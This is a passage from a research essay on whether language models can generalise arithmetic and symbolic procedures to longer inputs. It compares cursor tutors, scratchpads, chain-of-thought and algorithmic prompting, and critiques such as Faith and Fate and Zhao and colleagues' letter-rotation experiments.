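Qian and colleagues compare the tutor to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of an internal state and the symbol under the head, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A finite table can handle inputs of any length because all the information about the input is on the tape. In the tutor, the numbers and the output are the tapes and the cursor is the head. The transformer learns the table, which Qian and colleagues describe as programming the machine.

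Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, prove a general result of this kind. Suppose a program holds the tape and the training examples are complete records of a Turing machine at work. The machine has M combinations of state and symbol. The learner in the proof simply records, for every combination it meets, what the machine did next, and then looks up its own actions in this record. A combination that appears in at least a share ε/M of the problems of some length will be missing from all of m examples of that length with a probability of at most

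(1 − ε/M)^m ≤ e^(−mε/M)

If m is (M/ε) × log(M/δ), the right-hand side equals δ/M. There are at most M of these combinations, so the probability that the learner misses at least one is at most δ. The rarer combinations together affect only about a fraction ε of problems. The training problems must be long enough that every combination that matters in longer problems has started to appear. Beyond that length, the error stays small however long the problem is.

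The required number of examples is a worst case. For the four rules of copying, with ε and δ both at 1%, the formula gives about 2,400 examples of each length, although a single example contains all four rules. A more serious limitation is that the theorem applies to a learner that Malach and colleagues describe as simple string matching. They expect similar results for ordinary training methods but don't prove any. An ordinarily trained transformer might learn to rely on other features of the examples, such as their length. The theorem shows that complete demonstrations contain enough information to generalise to any length, but not whether a given model will use it.

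The comparison with a Turing machine also overstates how demanding the tutor is. A real Turing machine chooses its next action based on the symbol it reads, so one that added by itself would need rules for all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry. The model with a tutor never has to choose an action based on a digit, and only has to detect the end of the input.

Qian and colleagues also compare the method with imitation learning, in which a system learns to predict what an expert would do next from the situation and the actions so far. The usual danger is that the system makes a mistake and ends up in a situation that the expert never demonstrated. With the tutor, the seventieth round looks much like the third, so a model that has made no mistakes still faces familiar situations. But the demonstrations don't show how to recover from moving the cursor twice, and a single mistake of that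 kind would make the answer wrong.

Learning from complete records of a procedure is older than large language models. In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2016) trained a small recurrent network on records of which subprogram to call at each point. The network used a scratch pad with movable pointers, so it did not have to hold intermediate results in its own memory. It learned addition, sorting and turning 3D models to a standard position, and Reed and de Freitas emphasise that it needed only a few detailed examples instead of a huge number of uninformative ones. However, the network had to predict when to halt. The successor in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017) likewise ended a subprogram when the network's estimated probability of being finished rose above 0.5. If the tutor's end test comes from the program, T5 and GPT-3 had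 an easier job of deciding when to stop than these much smaller networks.

### Has the model learned the procedure?

A supporter of the tutor can argue that the model has learned to add in the same sense as a schoolchild. A child also keeps the digits on paper and marks the column with a finger, and we still say the child did the addition. The program doesn't choose the next step. It moves the cursor only when the model outputs that command, and if the model wrote "add" twice in a row, the answer would be wrong. In the earlier experiment with GPT-3, programs also did every calculation correctly, but accuracy still fell with length. So having a program do the sums can't be the whole reason for the tutor's success.

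A sceptic can reply that the program has taken over exactly what the model was bad at. Qian and colleagues traced the failures to locating digits, and the tutor has a cursor that locates them. The tutor also does the sums, stores the carry and probably detects the end. The model only has to repeat three words until it gets a signal. A table with four entries or a loop of a few lines in any programming language would also score 100%. On this view, the experiment supports the diagnosis, because the failures disappear when the model no longer has to locate digits, but the model has not become any better at locating them.

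For the three tasks in the paper, I mean the sceptic's account fits the experiment more closely.

Unlike the child in the comparison, the model doesn't look at the digits or work out what 8 and 7 make. The experiment also can't show that the more detailed demonstration made the difference, because the tutor changed several things at once and Qian and colleagues did not test them separately. Compared with the callable programs, the tutor added a cursor and an end test, kept the digits out of the model's output, and gave GPT-3 more examples. They did show that two pretrained transformers can repeat a short loop far more times than in any of their examples, without stopping early or drifting into something else.

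Malach and colleagues separated some of these factors in an experiment. As with the tutor, a program holds the text and moves pointers on command. But here the model reads the digit under each pointer, adds the digits and the carry itself, and writes down the result and the new carry. It also has to detect when the digits have run out, which a pointer indicates by returning a symbol such as "+". The researchers trained several small models from scratch on sums of up to five digits and tested them on sums of up to 1,000 digits. An answer counted as correct only if the model also reproduced every step exactly.

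Two of the models, Mamba and an LSTM, made no errors even at 1,000 digits. Mamba is a state space model, which reads a text token by token and keeps a summary of fixed size, and an LSTM is an older kind of recurrent network. Mamba also learned to multiply numbers of up to ten digits by one- or two-digit numbers, and it still made no errors when the longer number had 1,000 digits. These are the best results from two training runs per setting, so they show what the models can learn but not how consistently. Still, they answer part of the sceptic's objection, because the program doesn't have to do the sums, and the model can process the digits and still generalise to 200 times the training length.

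When Malach and colleagues trained Mamba on similar working but made it predict what each pointer would read, it did poorly even on sums of up to five digits. They also let it use a calculator through a single call per problem, into which it had to write both numbers. With the calculator, Mamba was perfect up to five digits but had little or no success beyond that. The calculator does all the arithmetic, but the model still has to copy two long numbers into the call. This agrees with what Qian and colleagues found for GPT-3 with callable programs, and it suggests that many small requests to a program can work where one large request fails.

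One reason to expect this of Mamba in particular is that its memory is fixed in size. Malach and colleagues prove that a model with such a memory must fail at long enough problems if it works alone or makes only one request. Once the model starts to write its answer, the rest depends only on the contents of its memory and, if it picks tokens at random, on chance. Without randomness, a memory with 1,000 possible states can lead to at most 1,000 different answers, while the number of possible sums grows about tenfold with each digit. The proof doesn't apply to ordinary transformers, which can look back at the whole text, and the poor result without pointers might not apply to them either.

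Malach and colleagues trained two transformers on the same records, with the same pointers, but both models failed on longer problems. They used Pythia, a conventional transformer, and a small version of Mistral in which attention covers only the last 512 tokens. Pythia, trained to multiply numbers of up to ten digits by a one-digit number, got 79% right at 20 digits and no more than 5% at any greater length tested.

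This seems to conflict with the 100% that T5 and GPT-3 scored, since both are transformers, but their task was easier. With the tutor, a 30-digit sum takes 92 items that follow one simple pattern. In the experiment by Malach and colleagues, the model has to move one pointer to the end of the first number and another to the end of the second before it can start adding. Both pointers start at the beginning of the input, so a 1,000-digit sum starts with about 3,000 moves. The model's working also contains digits, sums and carries. T5 and GPT-3 also had the advantage of pretraining. A transformer may be able to ignore an unfamiliar amount of earlier text when the pattern is very simple, but not when the steps depend on what it reads. Nobody seems to have tested the tutor on 1,000-digit sums, so it is unknown whether its scores would stay perfect.

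Other researchers have tried to do without the program. Hou, Brandfonbrener and Kakade (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, have a transformer rewrite the whole tape at each step with a small change. The model stores the state in its own text and has to find its place there. They report robust length generalisation on addition, multiplication, a simple method of fitting a model to data, and randomly generated Turing machines. *The Imitation Game* (2025) reports strong results on longer inputs after fine-tuning a model on step-by-step records that imitate a Turing machine on 18 tasks. The fine-tuned model did better than DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before it answers.

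These results are the best evidence against the sceptic, because the model carries out every step itself. But the methods require long outputs. If each column takes one step and the tape holds both numbers, the model must write about 1,800 digits for a 30-digit sum and about two million for a 1,000-digit sum. Both methods also rely on training with specially made records, so they don't show that a model could learn such a procedure from a few examples in a prompt.

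Yan and colleagues' slides list three shortcomings of the method: it doesn't work with only a few demonstrations, it needs retraining for each task, and it doesn't work at all without step-by-step demonstrations. The first is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the tutor needs few examples, unless 15 counts as more than a few. The second must refer to fine-tuned models such as T5, because GPT-3 only needed a new prompt.

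The third is the most restrictive. Qian and colleagues chose the actions themselves, and could choose well because they already knew how to copy, reverse and add. Their choice also settled in advance where the cursor starts, which way it moves and what counts as the end. They suggest that where no action sequence exists, one language model could write rough instructions and another could follow them, but they don't test this.

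## The case for written procedures in the prompt

The tutor needs a program that moves the cursor and does the sums, and somebody has to write a new one for each task. It would be simpler if the model wrote out the steps and carried them out itself, as text. A user would then need only a prompt with a few good examples, and the method could in principle work for any task people can work out on paper. The success of this approach has depended heavily on what the examples spell out.

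### Writing down the working

Because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, the scratchpad in *Show Your Work* gives it more tokens to work with on harder problems. For 29 + 57, the model learns to write four lines before the answer, 86:

| Line | What it records |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | the whole sum, with no carry yet |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so 6 goes into the answer and 1 is the carry |
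| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 |
| 0 8 6 | the last carry goes in front |

Each of the first three lines contains the digits that remain, the answer so far and the carry, so the model can continue from the latest line alone. The next two digits to add are always in the same places, just before the plus sign and just before the comma.

The researchers tested models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on sums of nine and ten digits, just beyond the eight in training. Models trained only on the answers failed completely on these longer sums. With the scratchpad, accuracy rose with model size, but Hou and colleagues call the gains modest, and two extra digits is a weak test. To check whether the models had simply learned more from the richer examples, the researchers also trained a model on the scratchpad first and then on direct answers. This brought no significant benefit, so the steps seem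 to help because the model can use them while producing the answer.

The working also gets long quickly. Because each line repeats digits, the working for two n-digit numbers contains about 1.5 × n × (n + 1) digits, which is 165 for ten-digit numbers and 513 for eighteen-digit ones. The models could write at most 512 tokens, and each digit was a token, so they could not have finished the working for numbers longer than 17 digits even if they had made no mistakes.

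### Showing where to look

The scratchpad records what the solver writes but not what it reads. In *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration*, Recchia (2021) recorded both. He fine-tuned the smallest GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, on 200 demonstrations of long division in which the answer was the remainder. The demonstrations take place on a grid like squared paper, where "write" puts a symbol into a square, "look" reads the symbol in a square, and "clear" wipes the area for rough work. Comments in curly brackets note what the solver has just found out, without changing the grid.

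To divide 1862 by 16, the solver must first see whether 16 goes into 18. The demonstration looks up the first digit of each number and adds a comment that the two 1s are equal. It then looks up the 6 and the 8 and adds a comment that the 8 is larger. Recchia trained separate models on fuller and sparser versions of the demonstrations and tested each on 500 new problems:

| What the demonstrations contained | Correct remainders |
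|---|---|
| answer only | 1.8% |
| "write" actions | 1.0% |
| "write" and "look" actions | 60.2% |
| "write" and "look" actions, with comments | 81.8% |

Writing out the intermediate results did not help until the demonstrations also showed where each digit came from. An earlier transformer, trained on two million examples without steps, scored just under 40% on this task. Recchia suggests that the "look" actions split one difficult pattern into several easy ones. Without them, the model would have to infer that only the first two digits of 1862 matter.

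The result depended partly on a script that tracked the grid and corrected the model whenever it read a square and produced the wrong symbol. These corrections were rare, but one misread digit can spoil a long division. The training and test problems also came from the same dataset, with numbers of one to eight digits. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small model can learn a procedure from few examples, but it doesn't test whether the model can solve longer problems.

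Recchia found the first mistake in each of the 91 wrong answers. In 44 of them, the model did the whole division correctly but miscopied the remainder into its final answer. In 13 it miscopied a number from one part of the grid to another, and in 12 it miscopied the question at the start. In total, 69 of the first mistakes, about three-quarters, were copying errors, and 18 were errors in comparing or subtracting numbers.

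### Chain of thought on longer problems

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the intermediate reasoning steps to the examples in few-shot prompts. One of their tasks was to join the last letters of the words in a name. The worked example for "Lady Gaga" takes "y" from "Lady" and "a" from "Gaga", then joins them to get "ya". All the names in the prompt had two words, but the test included names with three and four.

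PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, got nearly all the two-word names right, 94.8% of the three-word names and 63.0% of the four-word names. Without the written steps, it failed on the longer names. The 62-billion-parameter version scored 59.6% on three-word names and 13.4% on four-word names, and the 8-billion-parameter version got essentially none of the three- or four-word names right.

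A constant error rate per word would not produce such a steep drop. A score of 94.8% on three words implies about 98% accuracy per word, which would give 93% on four words, but the actual score was 63%. The drop may come from the last step, joining the letters. Finding the last letter of a word is the same task every time, but joining four letters is a bigger task than joining two, and the examples only joined two.

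Wei and colleagues also tested whether the steps help only because they give the model more tokens to compute with. LaMDA, another Google model, got 5.8% of the two-word names right when it answered directly and 77.5% with the chain of thought. It scored 7.2% when the examples contained a row of dots instead of the steps, and zero when the steps came after the answer. The content of the steps evidently matters, although nobody had trained LaMDA to use dots.

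Results also depend on who writes the examples. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's. Two of the researchers could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but the model did it perfectly with a third researcher's prompt, so it already had the ability.

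*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) objects that the original coin experiment stopped at four flips and that many tests of this kind need very few steps. Its own versions of both tasks require many more. Four steps are too few to distinguish a general procedure from one that works for a while and then breaks down.

### What the examples must not leave open

In *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, Akyürek and Akyürek (2022) tested whether written steps in the prompt help Codex add. They gave it three worked sums of up to six digits and tested it on sums of up to seven. In ordinary notation, the written steps did not help, and Codex did better with examples that contained only the answers. When they put commas between the digits, the answer-only examples stopped working and the written steps improved accuracy a great deal. Accuracy still stayed below what Codex achieved with answer-only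 examples in ordinary notation.

The likely reason is that Codex already had some way of adding numbers in the usual notation, and the column-by-column working interfered with it. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) similarly reports that models could follow explicit, detailed rules in the prompt on unfamiliar tasks, but that the rules gave no advantage on familiar ones.

With the comma notation, Akyürek and Akyürek removed or changed one part of the working at a time. Leaving out the digit to write and the carry lowered accuracy a lot. Leaving out the reversed answer, which the model writes first and then turns round, also lowered it. The carry is ambiguous in a line such as 1 + 8 + 9, and labelling it "c=1" raised accuracy at every length, including seven digits. The words "Starting from the rightmost column" also made a noticeable difference. Telling the model that it was a perfect calculator,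 and not just a robot, made almost no difference.

These comparisons used 100 sums per length, so a score near 50% could easily be off by ten points. Only the seven-digit sums were longer than the examples. The pattern is still plausible, because every change that helped removed something the model would otherwise have had to guess.

### Dividing a command before carrying it out

The SCAN dataset also tests length, but its task is to translate movement commands into sequences of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump around left" becomes four rounds of turning left and jumping. In the dataset's length split, the training commands need at most 22 actions, and the test commands need between 24 and 48. The longest test commands, such as "jump around left thrice and jump around right thrice", need 48 actions but contain only words that also occur in shorter commands.

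In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had the model split each command into shorter ones. The model then translated these in order, with each finished translation added to the prompt for the next. With 14 examples, Codex solved at least 99% of the length split, compared with 16% using chain of thought.

Notation contributed to this success. The examples write a repeated action as a multiplication, such as "JUMP" * 3, and a script expands it afterwards. Codex therefore never had to keep count while writing 48 actions in a row, a task similar to copying long rows of one digit, which GPT-3 failed to do. In *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation in Large Language Models*, Bueno, Gemmell and colleagues (2022) left the counting to the model, but had it explain its steps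 and put markup tokens between the symbols of its output to mark position and number. They found that longer problems required both the explanation and the markup. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the task did not extend it to problems as long.

### Algorithmic prompting

In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) make the most thorough attempt to leave nothing for the model to guess. Their example is 182 + 376. From right to left, 2 + 6 gives no carry, 8 + 7 gives a carry, and 1 + 3 plus the carry gives none. An ordinary scratchpad shows these carries without explaining them. The carries fit the correct rule, which is to carry when a column's total is above 9, but they also fit two wrong rules: carrying whenever one digit is odd and the other even, and always carrying in the second column. People take the correct rule for granted, but the example doesn't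 rule out the other two.

An algorithmic prompt closes these gaps by combining a worked example with an explanation of every step. To add 128 and 367, the model counts the digits and writes each number as a list. It takes the last digit of each list, 8 and 7, and adds them to the carry. It then writes out an equation showing how the new carry follows from the result. The model puts 5 into the answer, copies out the remaining digits, [1, 2] and [3, 6], and repeats the process. Because it drops each digit after using it, it always takes the last digit of a list and never has to find, say, the seventh from the right.

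Zhou and colleagues tested this method with Codex on four tasks. In one of them, parity, the model must determine whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Task | Longest example in the prompt | Length tested | Algorithmic prompt | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 | 19 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Subtraction | 5 | 14 | 65.6% | 16.7% |
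| Multiplication | 6 | 7 | 79.7% | 5.5% |
| Parity | 8 | 20 | 95.0% | 50.0% |

For the three arithmetic tasks, length means the number of digits in the answer. With only three examples in the prompt, the model handled additions almost four times as long as those examples. The tests stopped at 19 digits because the working for longer sums did not fit within Codex's 8,000-token limit. On parity, accuracy was still around 80% for lists of 30. The multiplication test was only one digit longer than the examples, so its result is less impressive than it looks. Of the four tasks, the model did worst on subtraction. The subtraction procedure takes twice as many steps as the one for addition, because which number is larger affects how the model must treat every digit.

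Zhou and colleagues tested whether a long prompt helps simply because it is long. They filled a prompt of the same length with ordinary examples of addition and subtraction, and accuracy did not improve. Removing detail from the written procedure lowered accuracy. Codex did significantly worse without the equation for the carry, or when it had to pick out digits by their position. It did extremely badly when prompted with the scratchpad format from *Show Your Work*. Like the detailed procedure, that format copies the remaining digits from line to line, so it presumably failed mainly because it doesn't explain where the carries come from.

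The researchers also tested whether Codex was following the written procedure or just imitating its layout while using what it had learned in pretraining. They put wrong digits into the calculations in the examples. When a minority of the steps were wrong, accuracy fell slightly. When every step was wrong, it fell to almost zero, as expected if the model follows the prompt. Whenever Codex got a sum right, all its intermediate steps were right too.

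Pretraining still affected how well the prompt worked. The prompt used "Len" for the length of a number and "Max" for the larger of two lengths. Replacing these with meaningless words lowered accuracy, and replacing them with "Str" and "Min", which have other meanings in programming, lowered it significantly. Codex followed the procedure, but it relied on what it had learned about ordinary and programming language to interpret the instructions. A model that had learned less about either might benefit less from the same prompt.

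### Giving each part its own prompt

Detailed working takes up space in the context and can interfere with the model's other work. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives each subtask to a separate prompt with its own examples. A controlling prompt decides which subtask comes next and passes on the results. If a problem is too long, a prompt can split it and call itself on the shorter pieces. An ordinary program can also take over a subtask that the model does badly.

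Zhou and colleagues tried a version of this on 50 word problems that need only addition but have large numbers. One model worked through the story and marked each sum it needed. A second model, with the algorithmic prompt for addition, computed each sum and returned it. This raised the share of correct answers from 27.4% to 55.8%. The additions went from 61.9% to 98.4% correct, but the first model set up only 57.7% of the problems correctly, down from 70.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this drop to the special tokens the first model had to insert into its reasoning.

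They also found a simpler way to save space. When the working no longer fitted, they deleted everything except the last completed step and let the model continue from there. This is possible because each step contains the full state, and it allowed the model to solve many of the unfinished problems, though not all. It would not work for a chain of thought that refers back to something several sentences earlier, because that text would have been deleted.

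### Prompting or fine-tuning

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) found that prompting taught models of up to about 100 billion parameters a procedure more reliably than fine-tuning did, even though fine-tuning can use thousands of examples instead of three. Fine-tuned models did not generalise to longer problems, with or without a scratchpad, because they learned shortcuts that don't follow the steps in order. Scratchpad examples in the prompt greatly improved performance, and larger models gained more. Fine-tuning a model that already did well with such a prompt had mixed results.

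This fits Qian and colleagues' results, in which written steps helped T5 much less than GPT-3. More examples may not cure the overfitting, because a shortcut can get the right answer on many thousands of short ones just as often as the real procedure. With a prompt, the model relies on a general ability to continue a pattern, which is also limited. When Zhou and colleagues gave Codex a scratchpad prompt for computing parity, its accuracy had fallen to chance at a length of about five, although the examples went up to eight.

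*Case-Based or Rule-Based* suggests that the problems with fine-tuning come partly from the examples. Its method, rule-following fine-tuning, trains the model to quote the rule for each step before carrying it out. After learning addition this way from sums of one to five digits, GPT-3.5-turbo could add numbers of up to twelve digits, and did far better than after fine-tuning on scratchpads. Codex reached nineteen digits from a prompt, though the two results can't be compared directly because the models and formats differ. Both methods improved on the scratchpad by stating the reason for each step as well as its result, which suggests that giving reasons matters more than whether the examples change the model's weights.

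### Steps that grow with the problem

Even the best prompts left errors, but with algorithmic prompting few were arithmetic errors. Codex never added two digits and a carry incorrectly. In 54% of its wrong answers, it miscopied the remaining digits of the second number. It also miscounted digits or garbled the answer so far. Most first mistakes came early in the working, when the lists were longest, rather than in the later steps, which went beyond the number of steps in any example.

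So the main difficulty was that one part of the loop grows, not that the loop repeats more often. In a five-digit sum, the model copies at most four digits of each number into the next step, and 20 digits in total. In a nineteen-digit sum, it starts by copying 18 digits of each number and has copied 342 by the end. Adding two digits is familiar at any length, but the model has only seen lists of four or five digits, so copying a list of 18 is new. The last step in joining letters has the same weakness. A demonstration can seem to use only small steps even though one of them grows with every digit. The tutor avoids this by leaving the numbers in place and moving a cursor.

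A longer input limit solves only part of this problem. Current models accept far more than 8,000 tokens, so the working for a nineteen-digit sum is no longer near the limit, but a longer text also gives the model more to copy and more places to lose track. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes scratchpads as hard to use reliably over long sequences, and says that nothing in them checks whether each state correctly follows from the previous one. When Takashiro and colleagues tested newer models on matching brackets, accuracy fell with length even though the prompt contained the complete algorithm, but the prompt did not include a full worked example. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on addition, accuracy with instructions but no examples also fell as the numbers grew, so we don't know how well the newer models would have done with an algorithmic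 prompt.

Hou and colleagues' method of rewriting the tape consists mostly of copying, so they expect a model that can copy text of any length to carry out long procedures too. To get such a model, before training they choose how the transformer will represent each token's position. A user who can only write a prompt cannot make that choice.

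## The case that demonstrations cannot be enough

Some researchers doubt that demonstrations, however detailed, can close the gap by themselves. One objection is that a model writing out steps only imitates sequences from its training data, so the steps go wrong when a problem departs from those data. Another is that the network itself has to change, because its number of layers is fixed while longer problems require more computation. The objections rest on different experiments, and either could be right without the other.

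### Fragments of familiar computations

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on three kinds of problem, including multiplication. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 59% of pairs of three-digit numbers, and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell close to zero as the numbers grew, and adding examples to the prompt did not change this trend.

They describe a calculation as a graph that links each number to the numbers it came from. To multiply 7 by 49, for instance, the solver first computes 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 4 = 28. Adding the 6 from 63 to the 8 from 28 gives 14, and adding the 1 from 14 to the 2 from 28 gives 3. The answer, 343, consists of that 3, the 4 from 14 and the 3 from 63. A scratchpad lists the numbers in this graph so that each comes after those it depends on.

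The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. These covered every pair of lengths up to four digits where the two lengths multiplied to no more than nine, so three by three digits was included but four by three was not. GPT-3 was nearly perfect on new problems of these sizes and much worse on larger ones. A model trained on scratchpads showing the full working was also nearly perfect within the familiar sizes, but it failed completely outside them.

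Models sometimes begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, an effect called grokking. To test for this, Dziri and colleagues trained on the bare answers for 60 passes, which cost $50,000, and on the scratchpads for 40 passes, which cost another $40,000. Accuracy on larger products did not improve.

Their explanation is that the model matches fragments of computations it has seen. If 7 × 9 = 63 with a carry of 6 occurs in thousands of training problems, the model can reproduce that fragment wherever it fits. It can then solve a test problem made up of such fragments even if it has no general method. To test this, they counted how often the partial computations for each problem occur in the training data, and compared the problems the model got right with those it got wrong. They attribute the model's successes partly to having seen these computations in training.

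Such a count can't settle the question, because a model that had learned the real procedure imperfectly would also do better on the parts that appeared most often in its training data. Short computations are also easier, not just more common.

Another of their findings is more troubling for the remedy. Some digits of a product are easy to guess without doing the multiplication. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and the first digit is closely related to their first digits. Dziri and colleagues measure this with relative information gain:

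relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output digit Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input digits X are known. The last digits of two factors leave no uncertainty about the last digit of their product, so the gain is 1. The models learned these shortcuts both with and without scratchpads, so writing out intermediate steps evidently doesn't force a model to use those steps.

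Dziri and colleagues go further, arguing that a model has no overall grasp of a problem because it generates text one token at a time, and that asking for steps can't change that. This claim is too strong, because Hou and colleagues' transformer also generates one token at a time, yet it generalised to longer multiplications.

The scratchpads may also have left in a step that grows with the size of the numbers. In the training problems, the partial products that the model had to line up and add contained at most twelve digits in total. For two five-digit numbers, they contain up to thirty. The same weakness limited algorithmic prompts, and it could account for part of the failure.

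### Two operations on four letters

Zhao and colleagues used the artificial strings of letters described earlier to control everything their models saw in training. They claim that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from training and only looks like reasoning. They call it a "brittle mirage" when a problem lies outside the training distribution, and warn that the output can be "fluent nonsense".

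Each question gives a four-letter string and two operations. Each operation is either "rotate", which shifts every letter thirteen places in the alphabet, or "move", which puts the first letter at the end. For ACIA with "rotate, then move", the model should write the intermediate string NPVN, note that a move remains, and answer PVNN.

On combinations from its training data, the model got 100% of the chains exactly right. On new combinations it almost always failed, but not always in the same place:

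| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Correct step | Correct answer | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–move, move–rotate | move–move | 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| rotate–move, move–rotate, move–move | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| rotate–move | move–rotate | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| move–rotate | rotate–move | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the first two rows, a wrong answer follows a correct intermediate step. For example, a model had to rotate AAAD twice. It correctly output NNNQ and a note that one rotation remained, but then moved the first letter to the end and answered NNQN instead of AAAD. In its training data, a move always followed an initial rotation.

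The model seems to have applied the wrong operation every time, even in the 0.01% of cases it got right. Zhao and colleagues trace those correct answers to strings such as ANAN, for which rotating and moving give the same result. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 possible ones, or about 0.006%, which rounds to the reported score.

In the last two rows, the model reaches the right answers through the wrong steps. The order of the two operations doesn't affect the result, so a model can follow the order it knows and still get the correct string. Asked to rotate ACIA and then move, it would write CIAA instead of NPVN as its first step and still finish with PVNN. A reader who saw only the answer would conclude that the model had followed the instructions.

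Zhao and colleagues also tested the models on an operation that never occurred in training, and the models scored zero. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because no learner could have known what the new operation does.

The model failed just as badly when the length of the strings changed. After training only on strings of four letters, it got none of the strings of two, three, five or six letters right. Asked to rotate and then move IGLLQ, it wrote the intermediate string TYY instead of VTYYD, and the answer TYYV instead of TYYDV. Its answer had four letters, like every answer in training. Changing the number of operations caused similar errors. When a model trained only on rotating strings twice was asked to rotate AABD once, it wrote eight letters of working and answered AABD, which is the result of rotating twice.

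A failure with new letters is harder to excuse. When the training strings contained only the letters A to M, the model could not move the first letter of NNNQ to the end. It produced AACE, which uses only letters from the training strings. Moving a letter doesn't depend on which letter it is, so this model had not learned the operation in a general form. However, a model trained from scratch can learn about a symbol only from its training data.

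### What the training data left open

These results are strong evidence that the models imitated their training data. Whether the results support a conclusion about chain of thought in general depends on what else the models could have learned from that data.

The alphabet has 26 letters, so rotate–rotate, which shifts every letter by thirteen places twice, always returns the original string. Rotate–move and move–rotate give the same answer as each other. The three training combinations in the first row of the table therefore produce only two kinds of answer, the original string and the string rotated once and moved once. The correct answer in the test is a string moved twice, a kind of answer the model has never written.

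The written steps also fit more than one rule. In the same training data, a rotation follows every move, so "after a move, rotate" fits the examples as well as "carry out the second instruction". Zhou and colleagues found the same problem with the carries in ordinary worked sums. A person would guess the intended rule because they already know that instructions are meant to be followed.

Zhao and colleagues partly address this by adding a third operation whose order does matter. After training on three of the four combinations of "move" and the new operation, models got 6.7% of chains right when tested on "move" twice and 9.2% when tested on the new operation twice. After training on only one order, they got none of the other order right. The researchers see these still very low scores as confirmation. But the training data still has the same gap, because the operation being tested never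 followed itself in training.

Two operations give only four combinations, so leaving one out removes a quarter of them. Twenty operations would give 400, and a model could see each operation followed by nearly every other. A rule such as "after a move, rotate" would then fail constantly during training. Zhao and colleagues did not test this many operations, and Liang and colleagues have reported contrary results.

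The length test has the same limitation. All the training strings had four letters, so no training example broke the rule "write four letters." One of Zhao and colleagues' checks shows that variety helps. When they packed the training strings together and cut the text into segments, the model was trained on a range of effective lengths and did better on unfamiliar ones. Padding every string to the same length did not help.

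### Does the size of the model matter?

The default model was tiny, with four layers, 32 numbers to represent each token, and about 68,000 parameters in total. The T5 model that Qian and colleagues fine-tuned is more than 3,000 times as large. Goedecke, a blogger who does not think the paper is very good, also notes that the model is small, but he puts it at about 600,000 parameters.

Zhao and colleagues answer this objection by testing models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters in two architectures. Larger models learned the training distribution faster but failed on the same new combinations and lengths, so the default model's size probably did not cause the failures. The results also held over a wide range of temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. However, all these models learned from the same narrow data, and a larger model can't recover a distinction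 that the data do not contain.

The tests on LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B are more relevant because both models had already seen a lot of varied text in pretraining. After fine-tuning on the letter problems, both scored 100% on familiar combinations. On new ones, LLaMA scored 8.52% and Qwen 0.01%. After training on problems with two operations, both scored zero on problems with one. On problems with three, LLaMA scored zero and Qwen 0.26%. Small disturbances in the question also greatly reduced accuracy. At a noise level of 5%, exact match fell to 32.3% for LLaMA and to about 10% for Qwen.

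The models failed on problems with one operation, even though they could carry out the first operation of a two-operation problem. They presumably had the skill, but fine-tuning had taught them to produce two steps every time. The training was very extensive for such a simple task, with 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about three million examples.

This is stronger evidence about fine-tuning on uniform data than about demonstrations in general. In the earlier studies of addition and parity, fine-tuned models also learned shortcuts, while prompted models followed written procedures more faithfully. Zhao and colleagues did not report a test in which LLaMA or Qwen was given a few worked chains in the prompt, with an explanation of what each operation does. Such a test would have been closer to the remedy Zhou and colleagues propose.

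### A very small amount of new data

The researchers also measured how much additional training a model needs to handle a new combination. When they mixed examples of that combination into the fine-tuning data, a share of about 0.00015 was enough for accuracy to rise quickly. If this is a share of the 456,976 four-letter strings, that is about 69 examples.

Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch. In their view, the new examples slightly expand what counts as in-distribution, but the model still has no abstract understanding of the operations. Developers who relied on this would have to add examples after every new failure.

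But the result also counts against the simplest version of the imitation view. A model that could only match strings it had seen would gain almost nothing from 69 examples, since nearly all the test strings would still be new. To do well on them, the model must already have had some reusable way of moving letters. On this reading, it needed only a few examples to learn how freely it could combine those moves.

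The recovery was more limited for unfamiliar strings, where fine-tuning helped mainly when its examples were close to the test strings. Once the examples and test strings differed in three positions, accuracy stayed low. So the models seem to have learned to perform the operations on familiar strings, but this ability did not extend far beyond them.

### The theorems behind the claim

Zhao and colleagues also present mathematical arguments that chain of thought must fail as problems become less familiar. One of them assumes that the probability of a correct answer is a product:

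P(correct) = P₀ × ρₐ^a × ρ_f^f × ρ_p^p × ρ_c^c

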